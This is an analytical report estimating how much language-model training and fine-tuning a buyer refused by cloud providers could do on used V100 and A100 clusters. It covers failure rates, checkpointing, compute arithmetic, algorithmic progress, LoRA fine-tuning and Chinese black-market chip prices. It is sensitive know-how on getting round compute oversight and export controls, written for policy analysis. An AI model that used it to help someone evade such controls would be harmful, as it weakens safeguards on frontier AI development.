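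Comparing all incidents with those on newer clusters gives a less favorable result. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months on two of Meta's A100 clusters. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a new B200 cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate for a recurring Meta training job.

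| Cluster | Approximate number of chips | Failures per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|
| Used V100s (Cao and colleagues) | 128 | 9.9 |
| Meta A100s, general research (Kokolis and colleagues) | 16,000 | 6.5 |
| New B200s (Lablup) | 504 | 4.9 |
| Meta A100s, mostly vision research (Kokolis and colleagues) | 8,000 | 2.3 |
| Meta training job (Salpekar and colleagues) | 32,000 | 2.3 |

The teams count failures differently. Without the 18 software restarts, the V100 rate drops to 6.8, about the same as on Meta's larger A100 cluster. That cluster's rate varied from about 2.5 to 17.5 over the year. The used cluster was probably only somewhat less reliable than a well-run new one.

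### Why one failure matters more in training

When a server fails during inference, other servers take over its users' requests. The V100 cluster has room for eight copies of the larger model, so losing one server removes at most an eighth of the cluster's capacity until somebody restarts the server. An ordinary training run stops when one server fails, because the chips work in step. It then restarts from the last saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint.

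The average time between failures therefore shrinks as the cluster grows:

time between failures = 1 / (number of servers × failures per server per day)

At the used cluster's rate, 16 servers would run for about six days between incidents. A 90-day run of 10^24 operations needs either 1,032 A100s in 129 servers, which would run for 19 hours between incidents, or 5,144 V100s in 643 servers, which would run for less than four hours. The rate comes from 128 V100s doing inference, so applying it to training on either cluster is a guess.

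Kokolis and colleagues give a formula for the share of time that a long run spends on useful work:

useful share ≈ [1 − *F* × (*u* + *c*/2)] / (1 + *w*/*c*)

*F* is the number of failures per minute across the cluster, *u* the minutes needed to restart, *c* the minutes between checkpoints and *w* the minutes needed to save one. The term *c*/2 appears because a failure destroys, on average, half a checkpoint interval's work. Saving more often reduces that loss but takes more time, and the best interval is roughly the square root of 2*w*/*F*.

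If saving a checkpoint takes five minutes and restarting takes 20, the A100 cluster should save about every 106 minutes, and 89% of its time would be useful. At the lower failure rate of Meta's vision cluster, the useful share would be 95%. For the V100 cluster, it would be only 73%.

Twenty minutes is optimistic for a small team. On the B200 cluster, which five companies ran together, Lablup found a median downtime of 1.9 hours with automatic restarts and 3.3 hours with manual ones. If every failure caused 3.3 hours of downtime, the A100 cluster would be down about 15% of the time and the V100 cluster nearly half the time. Spending on automatic recovery may well improve a used cluster more than spending on better chips.

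Training software can also limit the damage from chip failures. Salpekar and colleagues divide a cluster into groups that each hold a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group stops, and the others continue. They estimate that this raises useful time from 44% to 80% on about 98,000 GPUs. They tested its effect on model quality with only 256 GPUs and found no significant harm. An owner of used chips could benefit from the same idea, but Meta had to write its own communication software for it. V100s also have so little memory that each group would need many chips, and a failure in any one of them would stop the group.

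### Unknown history

A few bad servers can cause most of the trouble in a cluster. Lablup reports that three of the 63 B200 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. Some of these servers still worked but had become slow, which in training slows down every other chip. Kokolis and colleagues identified 40 "lemons", servers that repeatedly caused jobs to fail but that the usual checks missed. Removing them cut the failure rate of large jobs from 14% to 4%.

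Finding the unreliable servers took weeks of records, which a buyer of used servers rarely gets. The previous owner may have them, and has a reason to sell the worst servers first. There is no evidence that sellers commonly do this, but a buyer should at least ask for the error logs.

Testing is the other defense. Cao and colleagues stress-tested every part, discarded those that arrived faulty, and then tested again to find GPUs likely to fail early. They don't report how many they rejected, which would be the most useful figure for another buyer.

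A chip that passes a stress test can still fail in training. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), the heavy load of training can bring out defects that factory tests miss. The worst of these make a chip produce wrong numbers without reporting an error. In the Meta training job, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by wrong numbers to just seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days. They now run identical training steps on a server more than once and compare the results. A buyer of used servers could do the same before accepting a delivery.

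### Spares and warranties

Cao and colleagues recommend buying 10% extra GPUs because about 90% of the GPUs in an older supercomputer survived five years. For their cluster, that means 13 spare V100s, which cost less than $800 at 2026 prices. They needed one, and spare processors would have been more useful.

Owners of used accelerators can replace parts more easily than they can replace the vendor's repair service. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in IBM's AI clusters, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. Most used accelerators no longer have the maker's warranty, so their owners have to diagnose faults without the vendor's help. This matters little for a $60 V100, which the owner can throw away, but replacing a used A100 costs thousands of dollars.

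Some resellers offer support for the used hardware they sell. Core 4 Solutions offers to extend the one-year warranty on its 240-chip A100 cluster through a maintenance program with engineers on call 24 hours a day. But a group that wants to avoid depending on anyone may not want a reseller's engineers in its server room.

### Unusual racks and cooling

Large data centers often use equipment that doesn't fit anywhere else. The liquid-cooled servers in the Core 4 Solutions cluster, for instance, run on 48-volt power from their racks, so a buyer can't replace a broken one with just any cheap server.

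Individual modules have a similar problem on a smaller scale. The blogger tymscar used an adapter to put a used V100 module in a gaming PC, for £200 in total. That works well for running a model at home, but an adapter for one chip doesn't provide the fast links that a training cluster needs.

The auctioned supercomputer Cheyenne shows that even a complete machine can have many problems. Besides its faulty cooling, it had many custom-made parts and came without network cables, according to Data Center Dynamics' *US government puts retired Cheyenne supercomputer up for auction*. heise online's *Well-used supercomputer auctioned off for 480,000 US dollars* predicted that it would never run again.

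Liquid cooling is becoming more common in AI data centers, so more used clusters will have these problems. Jim O'Grady, who runs the equipment resale business of the server maker HPE, told ITPro's *The long goodnight* that few other companies will be able to handle such hardware. He has a commercial interest in that view, but a small buyer would find the hardware even harder to handle.

### Training on second-hand machines

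No one seems to have published an account of training a language model from scratch on a second-hand cluster. Some owners may have done it without saying so, particularly if they had reasons to avoid attention.

In the closest documented case, the old chips still belonged to their first owner. *RedPajama* (2024) describes training two language models on Summit, a US government supercomputer with V100s that went into service in 2018. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, used 3,072 V100s and about a trillion tokens of text. Its training took roughly 4 × 10^22 operations, about a 24th of the 10^24-operation run above. The smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, used 1,536 V100s and 800 billion tokens.

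The team had to compile PyTorch for Summit's unusual IBM processors and train in FP16, which requires scaling. They also couldn't use more chips for each model without enlarging the batches of data, which would have made the model learn less well. V100s that old can still train a useful small model, but Summit had a network designed for large scientific jobs and a national laboratory to maintain it. Somebody buying loose modules would have neither.

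Stanford students assembled about 1,200 servers from two retired supercomputers, one of which had belonged to the US Navy (insideHPC, *Stanford Student Program Gives Supercomputers a Second Life*, 2020). That is 75 times as many servers as Cao and colleagues had, so a university with enough willing students can do the physical work. However, the Stanford machines served general research, and the article doesn't mention language-model training.

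## How much training a used cluster can do

Without a published training run on a second-hand cluster, estimates of what one could train have to come from arithmetic. The three clusters below are the 128 V100s that Cao and colleagues assembled and the two A100 clusters that Core 4 Solutions has advertised, with 240 and 9,600 chips. Suppose each runs for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. For the 240 A100s at 40% utilization, the total is:

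240 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP

| Cluster | Assumed utilization | H100-equivalents | Training compute in 90 days | If utilization halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 V100s | 30% | 16 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 1.9 × 10^22 |
| 240 A100s | 40% | 76 | 2.3 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| 9,600 A100s | 40% | 3,000 | 9.3 × 10^24 | 4.7 × 10^24 |

Meta reached 48% utilization on 2,048 A100s, so 40% is reasonable for a competent team with a good network. The figure for the V100s is lower because their small memories and slow links leave them idle more often.

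The last column matters most for the biggest cluster. It has 1,200 servers, and one of them would break down about every two hours at the failure rate of the used V100 cluster. If saving a checkpoint takes five minutes and restarting takes 20, the formula from Kokolis and colleagues implies that the cluster would spend only 60% of its time on useful training. A cluster that reaches 40% utilization while running would average 24% overall. At the lower failure rate of Meta's vision cluster, it would average 33%.

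A lower total has a smaller effect on the size of the model. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens for each parameter. At six operations per parameter per token, a run of *C* operations then suits a model with *N* parameters, where:

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so N = √(C/120)

That gives about 18 billion parameters for the V100s, 44 billion for the 240 A100s and 280 billion for the 9,600 A100s. Under the rule, model size grows with the square root of compute, so halving the utilization shrinks the model by only about 30%. Many developers now train smaller models on much more text than the rule suggests, because a small model is cheaper to run.

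### Known models on the same scale

BigScience trained its BLOOM model, released in 2022, on 384 A100s, with another 32 in reserve, according to *Stronger Together* (2023). BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and was trained on 350 billion tokens, which works out to 3.7 × 10^23 operations. The 240-chip cluster could do the same work in under five months.

Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 floating-point operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B. DeepSeek and OpenAI released these as open models in 2025, so anyone can download the parameters. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations for the largest Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024.

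| Training run | FLOP | 128 V100s | 240 A100s | 9,600 A100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.4 years | 4.7 months | 4 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 26 years | 4.2 years | 39 days |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | 33 years | 5.3 years | 48 days |
| Largest Llama 3.1 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 250 years | 40 years | 1 year |
| A run of 10^26 | 10^26 | 660 years | 106 years | 2.6 years |

In a little over three months, the V100s could train a model like the 7-billion-parameter one that the RedPajama team trained on Summit. Training a much larger model on them isn't feasible.

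The larger cluster's 9,600 A100s could do the arithmetic for either of the 2025 models in a little over three months, even at half the assumed utilization. Training also requires enough memory and a fast enough network. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory, because all 671 billion parameters still have to be stored. At 16 bytes each, they would fill about 270 of the cluster's 40GB A100s, spread across 34 servers. Those chips would have to exchange data at nearly every layer, so whether the cluster could reach even 20% utilization on such a model depends on its network.

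Open models have also advanced since 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that training compute has grown about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. If the best open models have kept to that pace, which is a guess, those released in 2026 took something like 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The 9,600 A100s would need more than six months to do that many.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

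Leading labs usually keep their training compute secret, but Anthropic has disclosed some information about its own. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to a post by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (covered in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026)). His colleague Sam McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure and that some models took considerably less (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)).

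McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes training after the first, text-reading stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). "Most" allows for exceptions, though, and one reply to backslashN pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

A used cluster the size of the one advertised on eBay could, on paper, do the training computation for a 2026 frontier model in 2.6 years. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $21 million, on top of the $59.7 million asking price. With the failures described above, the run could take more than four years. No firm would choose to do this, because the model would be badly out of date by the time it was finished.

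The gap is still smaller than most people would have guessed before the disclosure. In 90 days, the cluster could do about a tenth of the training for a model that took 10^26 operations, and a larger share for the Claude models that took "considerably less". Since June, Anthropic has recommended that rules for large developers apply from 10^25 operations, which the cluster would reach in just over three months.

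### Why a lab needs far more than one run

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in December 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The estimate draws on OpenAI's disclosed electrical power. The 9,600 A100s, equivalent to 3,000 H100s, have less than a five-hundredth of that capacity. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five labs in the data, had about 200 times the cluster's capacity. Global capacity had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

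OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and training, and the rest for serving users. At the same utilization, the research half of its December capacity could do the cluster's 90 days of work in under eight hours.

Training a frontier model takes around 10^26 operations, but labs also need compute for work other than final training runs. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, with a smaller part going to final training runs, and that other labs show the same pattern.

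Before committing to a big run, developers have to try each change on small models, adjust the settings at several sizes, and extrapolate. The settings alone can decide the result. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found it nearly impossible to scale up one older training method with large batches of data, but another team had nearly closed the gap with the standard method by finding better settings. Some large runs also fail, as BigScience's 104-billion-parameter model did.

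Generating training data takes compute too. Developers often use one model to write or rewrite text for training another, which takes about two operations per parameter per token. Generating a trillion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model therefore takes 1.4 × 10^23 operations. That is less than the 240 A100s perform in a 90-day training run, but generating text uses chips much less efficiently than training does. At 10% utilization, the job would occupy the cluster for seven months.

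Reinforcement learning has a similar cost, because it also involves writing a great deal of text.

Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spends the price of the eBay cluster in a little over half a day.

A smaller actor can skip some of this work by copying a published recipe. Over a full year at 40% utilization, the 9,600 A100s would do 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If the owner used four fifths of that for experiments, data and failures, 7.6 × 10^24 would be left for a final run, which is more than gpt-oss-120B took. On the same terms, the 240-chip cluster would have 1.9 × 10^23 left, about half of what BLOOM took, so its owner would have little room for mistakes.

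### How long labs train on a chip

Epoch AI measured how long chip designs stay in use for frontier training, from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It counted a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, and found 149 such models, trained on 14 chip designs. It excluded designs used to train a frontier model in the previous seven months, since labs might use them again.

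The five remaining designs from the V100 onward had a median of 3.9 years and a range of 2.3 to 4.5. The seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years. Epoch AI considers the newer group a better guide because AI training became an industrial business with the V100. Designs since then have trained an average of 9.3 frontier models each, compared with 2.1 before.

Five chips is a small sample, and the method has some biases. Labs often publish a model weeks or months after training it, which makes the lifespans look slightly too long. Leaving out chips that labs still use probably makes them look too short, because long-lived designs are the most likely to be missing. The hardware used to train some models is also unknown, though Epoch AI thinks this could affect the result in only nine cases.

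A bigger problem has since emerged with the ranking, which depends on training compute that outsiders mostly have to estimate. Anthropic now says their estimates of its training compute are too high. A model can also advance the frontier of ability without its training run being among the ten largest.

Taken at face value, the study implies that labs no longer train frontier models on the A100, as Epoch AI assumes. NVIDIA released the chip in 2020, so even the longest lifespan in the sample would have ended by 2025. The H100 came out in 2022, so a median lifespan would end in 2026. If it follows the pattern, labs will soon stop training frontier models on it, and more H100s may reach the resale market unless they are still needed for inference.

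The study doesn't show that old chips can't train good models. A lab stops using A100s for its biggest runs because it can get something better, and an outsider may not have that choice. Epoch AI repeated the analysis for a broader set of notable models and found lifespans of up to 6.5 years, so somebody was still getting noteworthy results from a chip long after the leading labs had moved on. (The median in that set was lower, at 2.1 years, because it includes unpopular chips that few developers ever used.)

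### How fast the requirement is falling

The comparisons so far ignore the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that this requirement falls about sixfold a year. They first combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* like this:

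C = k × log F + b

Here *k* is the gain from extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the same Llama family, where Meta had kept the methods constant, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The required compute therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

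These estimates are very uncertain. The central estimates from the three Llama families are 4, 5 and 20 times a year, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the highest figure but found no good reason to exclude it.

Other estimates are mostly lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the requirement halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. At the high end, *The Closing Window* (2026) quotes a range of 3 to 60.

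The next table shows how many years it would take, at this rate, before a 90-day run on a used cluster could match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train with the methods of late 2026.

| Cluster | If the requirement falls 6 times a year | If it falls 2.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 128 V100s | 4.4 years | 8.0 years |
| 240 A100s | 3.4 years | 6.1 years |
| 9,600 A100s | 1.3 years | 2.4 years |

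At the slower rate, an owner of 9,600 A100s who started a 10^26-operation run today would finish at about the same time as one who waited 2.4 years and then trained for 90 days. At the faster rate, the owner who waited would finish a year earlier. So nobody gains much by tying up a small cluster for years on a single model. Hardware this old may also fail before the longer waits are over, and software support for the V100 will certainly have ended by then.

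### Whether small clusters share in the gains

Ho and colleagues' study of 231 models implied that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They acknowledge assuming that better methods help equally at every scale, and Gundlach and colleagues object to this assumption. They tried to reproduce the gain by removing improvements from a small model one at a time. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10, and adding others from the literature still left the total below 100.

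Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain in the move from LSTMs, an older type of language model, to transformers, the type now in general use. The transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they extended the trend to 2023 budgets, they estimated a total gain of about 3,400-fold from all the improvements. They conclude that algorithmic progress has favored developers with large budgets.

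Even the weakest of the three clusters is big enough to benefit from the transformer, because these experiments were far smaller than the training it could do. The models had at most 29 million parameters, and a transformer can reach the performance targets with around 10^15 operations. The 128 V100s could do more than ten million times as much in 90 days. Their total of 3.7 × 10^22 operations is above the 1.3 × 10^22 that Gundlach and colleagues use as the typical budget for 2023, where the large gains apply.

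The objection is stronger for future methods. A method that labs develop for runs of 10^26 operations might help little at 10^23. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by 10% at 10^20 operations and fourfold at 10^25. If new methods behave like that, the table's waiting times for the 240 A100s and the V100s are too short, and the largest cluster has a greater advantage than its size alone would give it.

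The historical rate may not continue, either. The switch to transformers was a single event, and everyone has now made it. Gundlach and colleagues note that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over LSTMs grows every year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. Long-term progress measured against an old method is therefore a poor guide to how much methods will improve from this year to next.

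### Methods that labs keep secret

A cluster owner can benefit only from training methods it knows about. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data (IT之家). If that is true, even rich and expert companies don't know all of Anthropic's methods, and a startup with used A100s probably knows even fewer.

An owner whose methods are one year old needs an estimated 2.7 to 6 times as much compute as a leading lab to get the same result. A 90-day run on the 9,600 A100s would then match what a leading lab could do with 1.6 to 3.5 × 10^24 operations.

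Secrets do get out, however, because researchers change jobs and developers of open models often publish detailed descriptions of how they trained them. DeepSeek, for example, published papers explaining its 8-bit training and its mixture-of-experts design. The delay is hard to measure because only the labs know when they first used a method, but a year or so seems plausible for ideas that can be explained in a paper. Carefully built collections of data and practice problems are harder to copy and may never leak.

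Smaller developers can also train their models on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the compute for the final run doesn't include the compute used to make the stronger model. Smaller developers don't have to supply that compute themselves, so distillation could make the compute they need fall faster than sixfold a year, as long as someone else keeps building stronger models and lets others use them.

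### Starting from a model that someone else trained

The simplest alternative to training a model from scratch is to download a finished one and modify it. For example, gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train, which would keep 240 A100s busy for more than five years.

Fine-tuning takes little arithmetic by comparison. Adjusting all the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9, or 4.2 × 10^20, operations. The V100 cluster could do that in about a day and eight A100s in five days. Many fine-tuning jobs use a hundredth as much text.

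Memory is the harder constraint, since adjusting every parameter of a model this size takes at least 14 of the 80GB A100s. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method from 2021, avoids most of this by leaving the original parameters alone. Where the model has a large table of numbers *W*, with *d* rows and *d* columns, LoRA adds the product of two thin ones:

W' = W + B × A

*B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns. If *d* is 8,192 and *r* is 16, the two thin tables together hold 262,144 numbers, while *W* holds 67 million. The training program keeps its extra records only for *A* and *B*, so memory use falls to little more than the model itself, about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Storing the frozen parameters at half a byte each reduces that to 35 gigabytes, which fits on a single 80GB A100 that costs about $5,000 used.

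Reinforcement learning on an open model takes more computing but is still feasible. Suppose an owner has 10,000 practice problems, and a 70-billion-parameter model generates 64 answers to each at 5,000 tokens per answer, for a total of 3.2 billion tokens. Generating them at 10% utilization and training on them at 40% would take the 240 A100s a little over a day. A real project would repeat this many times with different problems and settings, so it would more realistically take several weeks.

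Some evidence suggests that this later stage can change a model a great deal. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text (Radar Digital). The tests weren't run in quite the same way for every model, and the labs haven't said how much compute the later stage took. An outsider also needs good practice problems, which may be harder to get than chips.

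For a group that cloud companies have refused, fine-tuning probably matters more than training from scratch. The group can start from a model far better than any it could train itself, and nobody can take back a copy it has already downloaded. But a large used cluster then matters less, since a single server is enough for most fine-tuning.

A medium-sized cluster is most useful for modifying the largest open models. Adjusting all of DeepSeek-R1's parameters takes about 10,700 gigabytes of memory, which would fill 134 of the 80GB A100s, far more than one server holds. The 240-chip cluster has enough memory for that, but the V100 cluster, with 2,048 gigabytes in total, doesn't.

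Training from scratch still makes sense in some cases. An open model's developer may have removed a subject, such as dangerous biology, from the training data, and brief fine-tuning may not restore deep knowledge of it. A country may want a model trained mainly on its own language. Developers could also stop releasing their best models, in which case followers would have only the last ones they downloaded.

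### Evidence that would narrow the estimates

The most useful evidence would be a complete training run on second-hand A100s, with records of utilization, lost hours and staff time. A run of 10^23 operations would take the 240-chip cluster about 39 days at the 40% utilization assumed here. The 40% comes from Meta, which has far better engineers and networks than most buyers of used chips, so even a failed run would be informative if the team explained what went wrong.

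Researchers could test whether algorithmic progress helps small clusters as much as large ones by training models with the published methods of 2023 and of 2026, at several sizes between 10^21 and 10^24 operations. If the newer methods save a similar share of compute at each size, small clusters should benefit from future progress about as much as large ones. If the savings shrink at the lower end, Gundlach and colleagues' objection applies to the clusters that smaller actors can afford.

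Developers of open models could help by publishing the compute used for the whole project, including failed runs, not just the final run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they allocate their compute. These reports would show how much of that compute a follower might be able to skip.

To compare fine-tuning with training from scratch, two teams could each get an identical used cluster for three months, one to fine-tune the best open model and the other to train a new one. The team with the open model would almost certainly do better on general tasks. The comparison would be more informative on subjects that the open model's developer had deliberately left out of its training.

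## What refusal costs a buyer who turns to used hardware

Nobody has published what a group refused by cloud companies pays for used accelerators. The closest case is China, where the US stopped NVIDIA from selling A100s and H100s in September 2022 and buyers have been getting them from unofficial dealers ever since.

### Prices in China

*China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June that the price of an A100 server in China had risen from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 yuan ($82,000). The US had stepped up its investigations of chip smuggling at the end of 2025, and Taiwan and Malaysia had tightened their own controls.

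The Financial Times got the figures from several unnamed chip traders, and traders who hold stock have a reason to quote high prices. Two other summaries of the newspaper's reporting, OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market* and Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices*, leave out the A100 but give price increases for newer hardware. An eight-chip server of B300s, a later version of the B200, rose from 4 million yuan to over 8 million ($1.1 million) in six months. A workstation card with 96GB of memory, popular with AI startups, rose from 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000.

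A server usually holds eight A100s, though none of these reports gives the number. At eight chips per server, the price rose from about $3,400 a chip to $10,250. The higher price is two thirds more than Core 4 Solutions asked per chip for its 9,600-chip cluster in the US, and slightly less than it asked per chip for its 240-chip cluster. TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* put a single A100 at $20,000 to $30,000 in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the server prices. Either the servers held fewer than eight chips or one of the figures is badly wrong, so the tripling in price is better evidence than any price per chip.

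Prices haven't always been higher in China than in the US. Soon after the ban, vendors offered Reuters reporters single A100s for $20,000, twice the usual price, according to an article that TechPowerUp reposted. But in 2024, renting A100s was cheaper in China than in the US (GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*). By November 2026, B300 servers were priced at five to six times the US price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026).

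| Hardware | Price in China | Price in the US |
|---|---|---|
| One A100, soon after the ban | $20,000 | about $10,000 |
| Eight rented A100s, 2024 | $6 an hour | $10 an hour |
| A100 server, June 2026 | up to $82,000 | $50,000 to $86,000 |
| B300 server, June 2026 | $1.1 million | $400,000 |
| B300 server, November 2026 | up to $3.4 million | about $600,000 |

The US price for the A100 server is eight times the per-chip price Core 4 Solutions asked for its two clusters. If the Chinese servers held eight chips each, old hardware in June 2026 cost between 0% and about 65% more in China than in the US, depending on which US cluster is the benchmark, while new hardware cost nearly three times the US price. One likely reason for the smaller premium on A100s is that many entered China legally before the ban, so dealers don't have to smuggle every one they sell.

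### Gaming cards, repairs and rentals

Some Chinese buyers have turned to gaming GPUs instead. Digital Citizen's *China’s Nvidia Black Market Prices Surge as Chip Smuggling Routes Close* reports that these cards can handle some inference tasks but can't fully replace data center chips. In 2025, Chinese data centers with excess capacity were selling refurbished gaming cards with 48GB of memory for up to $5,500 (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*). The cards have no fast links to each other, so they are a poor choice for large training runs.

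Others rebuild used A100s and H100s into cheap inference systems, according to a Digitimes report covered by Tom's Hardware. Like the gaming cards, these systems help companies run models but do little to help train them.

A repair trade has also grown in China. About a dozen small firms there were fixing NVIDIA chips in mid-2025, mostly H100s but also A100s (BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025)). One charged $1,400 to $2,800 per chip, and another could repair 200 chips a month, according to TechSpot. Few owners in the US would pay that much for a repair, since a dealer there offered a 40GB A100 module for $2,300.

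NVIDIA refuses to service restricted hardware, but this adds little to a buyer's costs where independent repairers are available. If 9% of GPUs fail each year, as David Bader estimates, independent repairs would cost an average of $130 to $250 per chip per year. Repairers can only stay in business where enough people run the same chips, so a lone group elsewhere would have to throw broken chips away.

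In April 2026, Reuters reporters Pan, Mo and Chen found that some Chinese companies that couldn't afford B300 servers, which use the newest chips, were considering renting them for up to 190,000 yuan a month. The servers sold for about $1 million, or roughly three years' rent at that rate. In the US, the purchase price equaled about one year's rent, based on rents for the slightly older B200. Many Chinese companies also avoid having NVIDIA hardware on their books for fear of US sanctions, according to The Standard, which carried the same Reuters report. Being refused new chips has therefore made owning them less attractive compared with renting, as long as someone nearby already has the chips and will rent them out.

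### What Chinese developers trained, and what they lost

DeepSeek's V3, from 2024, is the best-documented model trained on restricted chips. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 with slower links, which the US had also banned by then. Training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or just under two months. The H800s' combined peak speed equals that of about 6,500 A100s, fewer than Core 4 Solutions advertised on eBay. But they were recent chips in a purpose-built cluster, so V3 isn't evidence that a second-hand cluster would have worked.

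DeepSeek's parent company, the investment fund High-Flyer, built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s that it bought new before the ban. They were PCIe cards with slow links, so its engineers wrote their own communication software to compensate. A refused buyer with the same number of used cards would need similarly skilled engineers.

Chinese developers have said that a shortage of computing power holds them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its report on V3.2 in late 2025, DeepSeek said the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could put a huge amount into research.

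None of them put a figure on the loss, and a shortage is a convenient explanation for trailing a competitor. The shortage hasn't stopped their growth. MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen each reported that customers' use of their models had risen as much as six- or sevenfold in February and March 2026 compared with December, according to a Morgan Stanley note cited by Pan and colleagues.

### Limits of the comparison

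Large Chinese developers have resources that a small group refused by a cloud company would lack. Chinese companies reportedly bought a million NVIDIA GPUs in a single year, largely versions built to comply with export rules (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*). They can also buy domestic chips from Huawei or Alibaba, and the state steers large customers toward these chips. In 2025, for instance, Chinese state media announced that the telecommunications company China Unicom would use Alibaba's chips in one of its data centers (Fortune, 2025).

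Refused buyers also get plenty of new restricted chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth has reached China, which is enough power for about a million H100s with their servers and cooling. Refused buyers with enough money evidently don't have to settle for old hardware.

The comparison probably overstates the price a refused buyer in the US would pay. A US group that every cloud has turned away can still order A100s from an ordinary dealer at the usual price, unless dealers refuse it as well. It doesn't have to get the hardware across a border or pay a trader extra for risking prosecution.

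The Chinese case also differs from a cloud cutoff because US controls at first stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting them through the cloud (Egan and Heim, 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*). The June 2026 prices therefore come from a time when Chinese developers could still rent abroad. Buyers might have paid more if they had had nowhere to rent.

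### Renting compared with owning

A customer who can still choose between renting and buying can start by comparing the purchase price with the rent. At $6,200 a chip and Silicon Data's December 2025 rent of $1.35 an hour, the purchase price would cover about 4,600 hours of rental, or a little over six months of continuous use.

Rents have risen since then. Digital Citizen reports that an H100 rents for close to $3 an hour, up from just under $2 in January 2026, and a B200 for $5.50 to $5.80. It gives no figure for the A100, saying only that its rent is "reportedly increasing". If the A100's rent has also risen by half, it is now about $2.00 an hour, and $6,200 would pay for only 3,100 hours.

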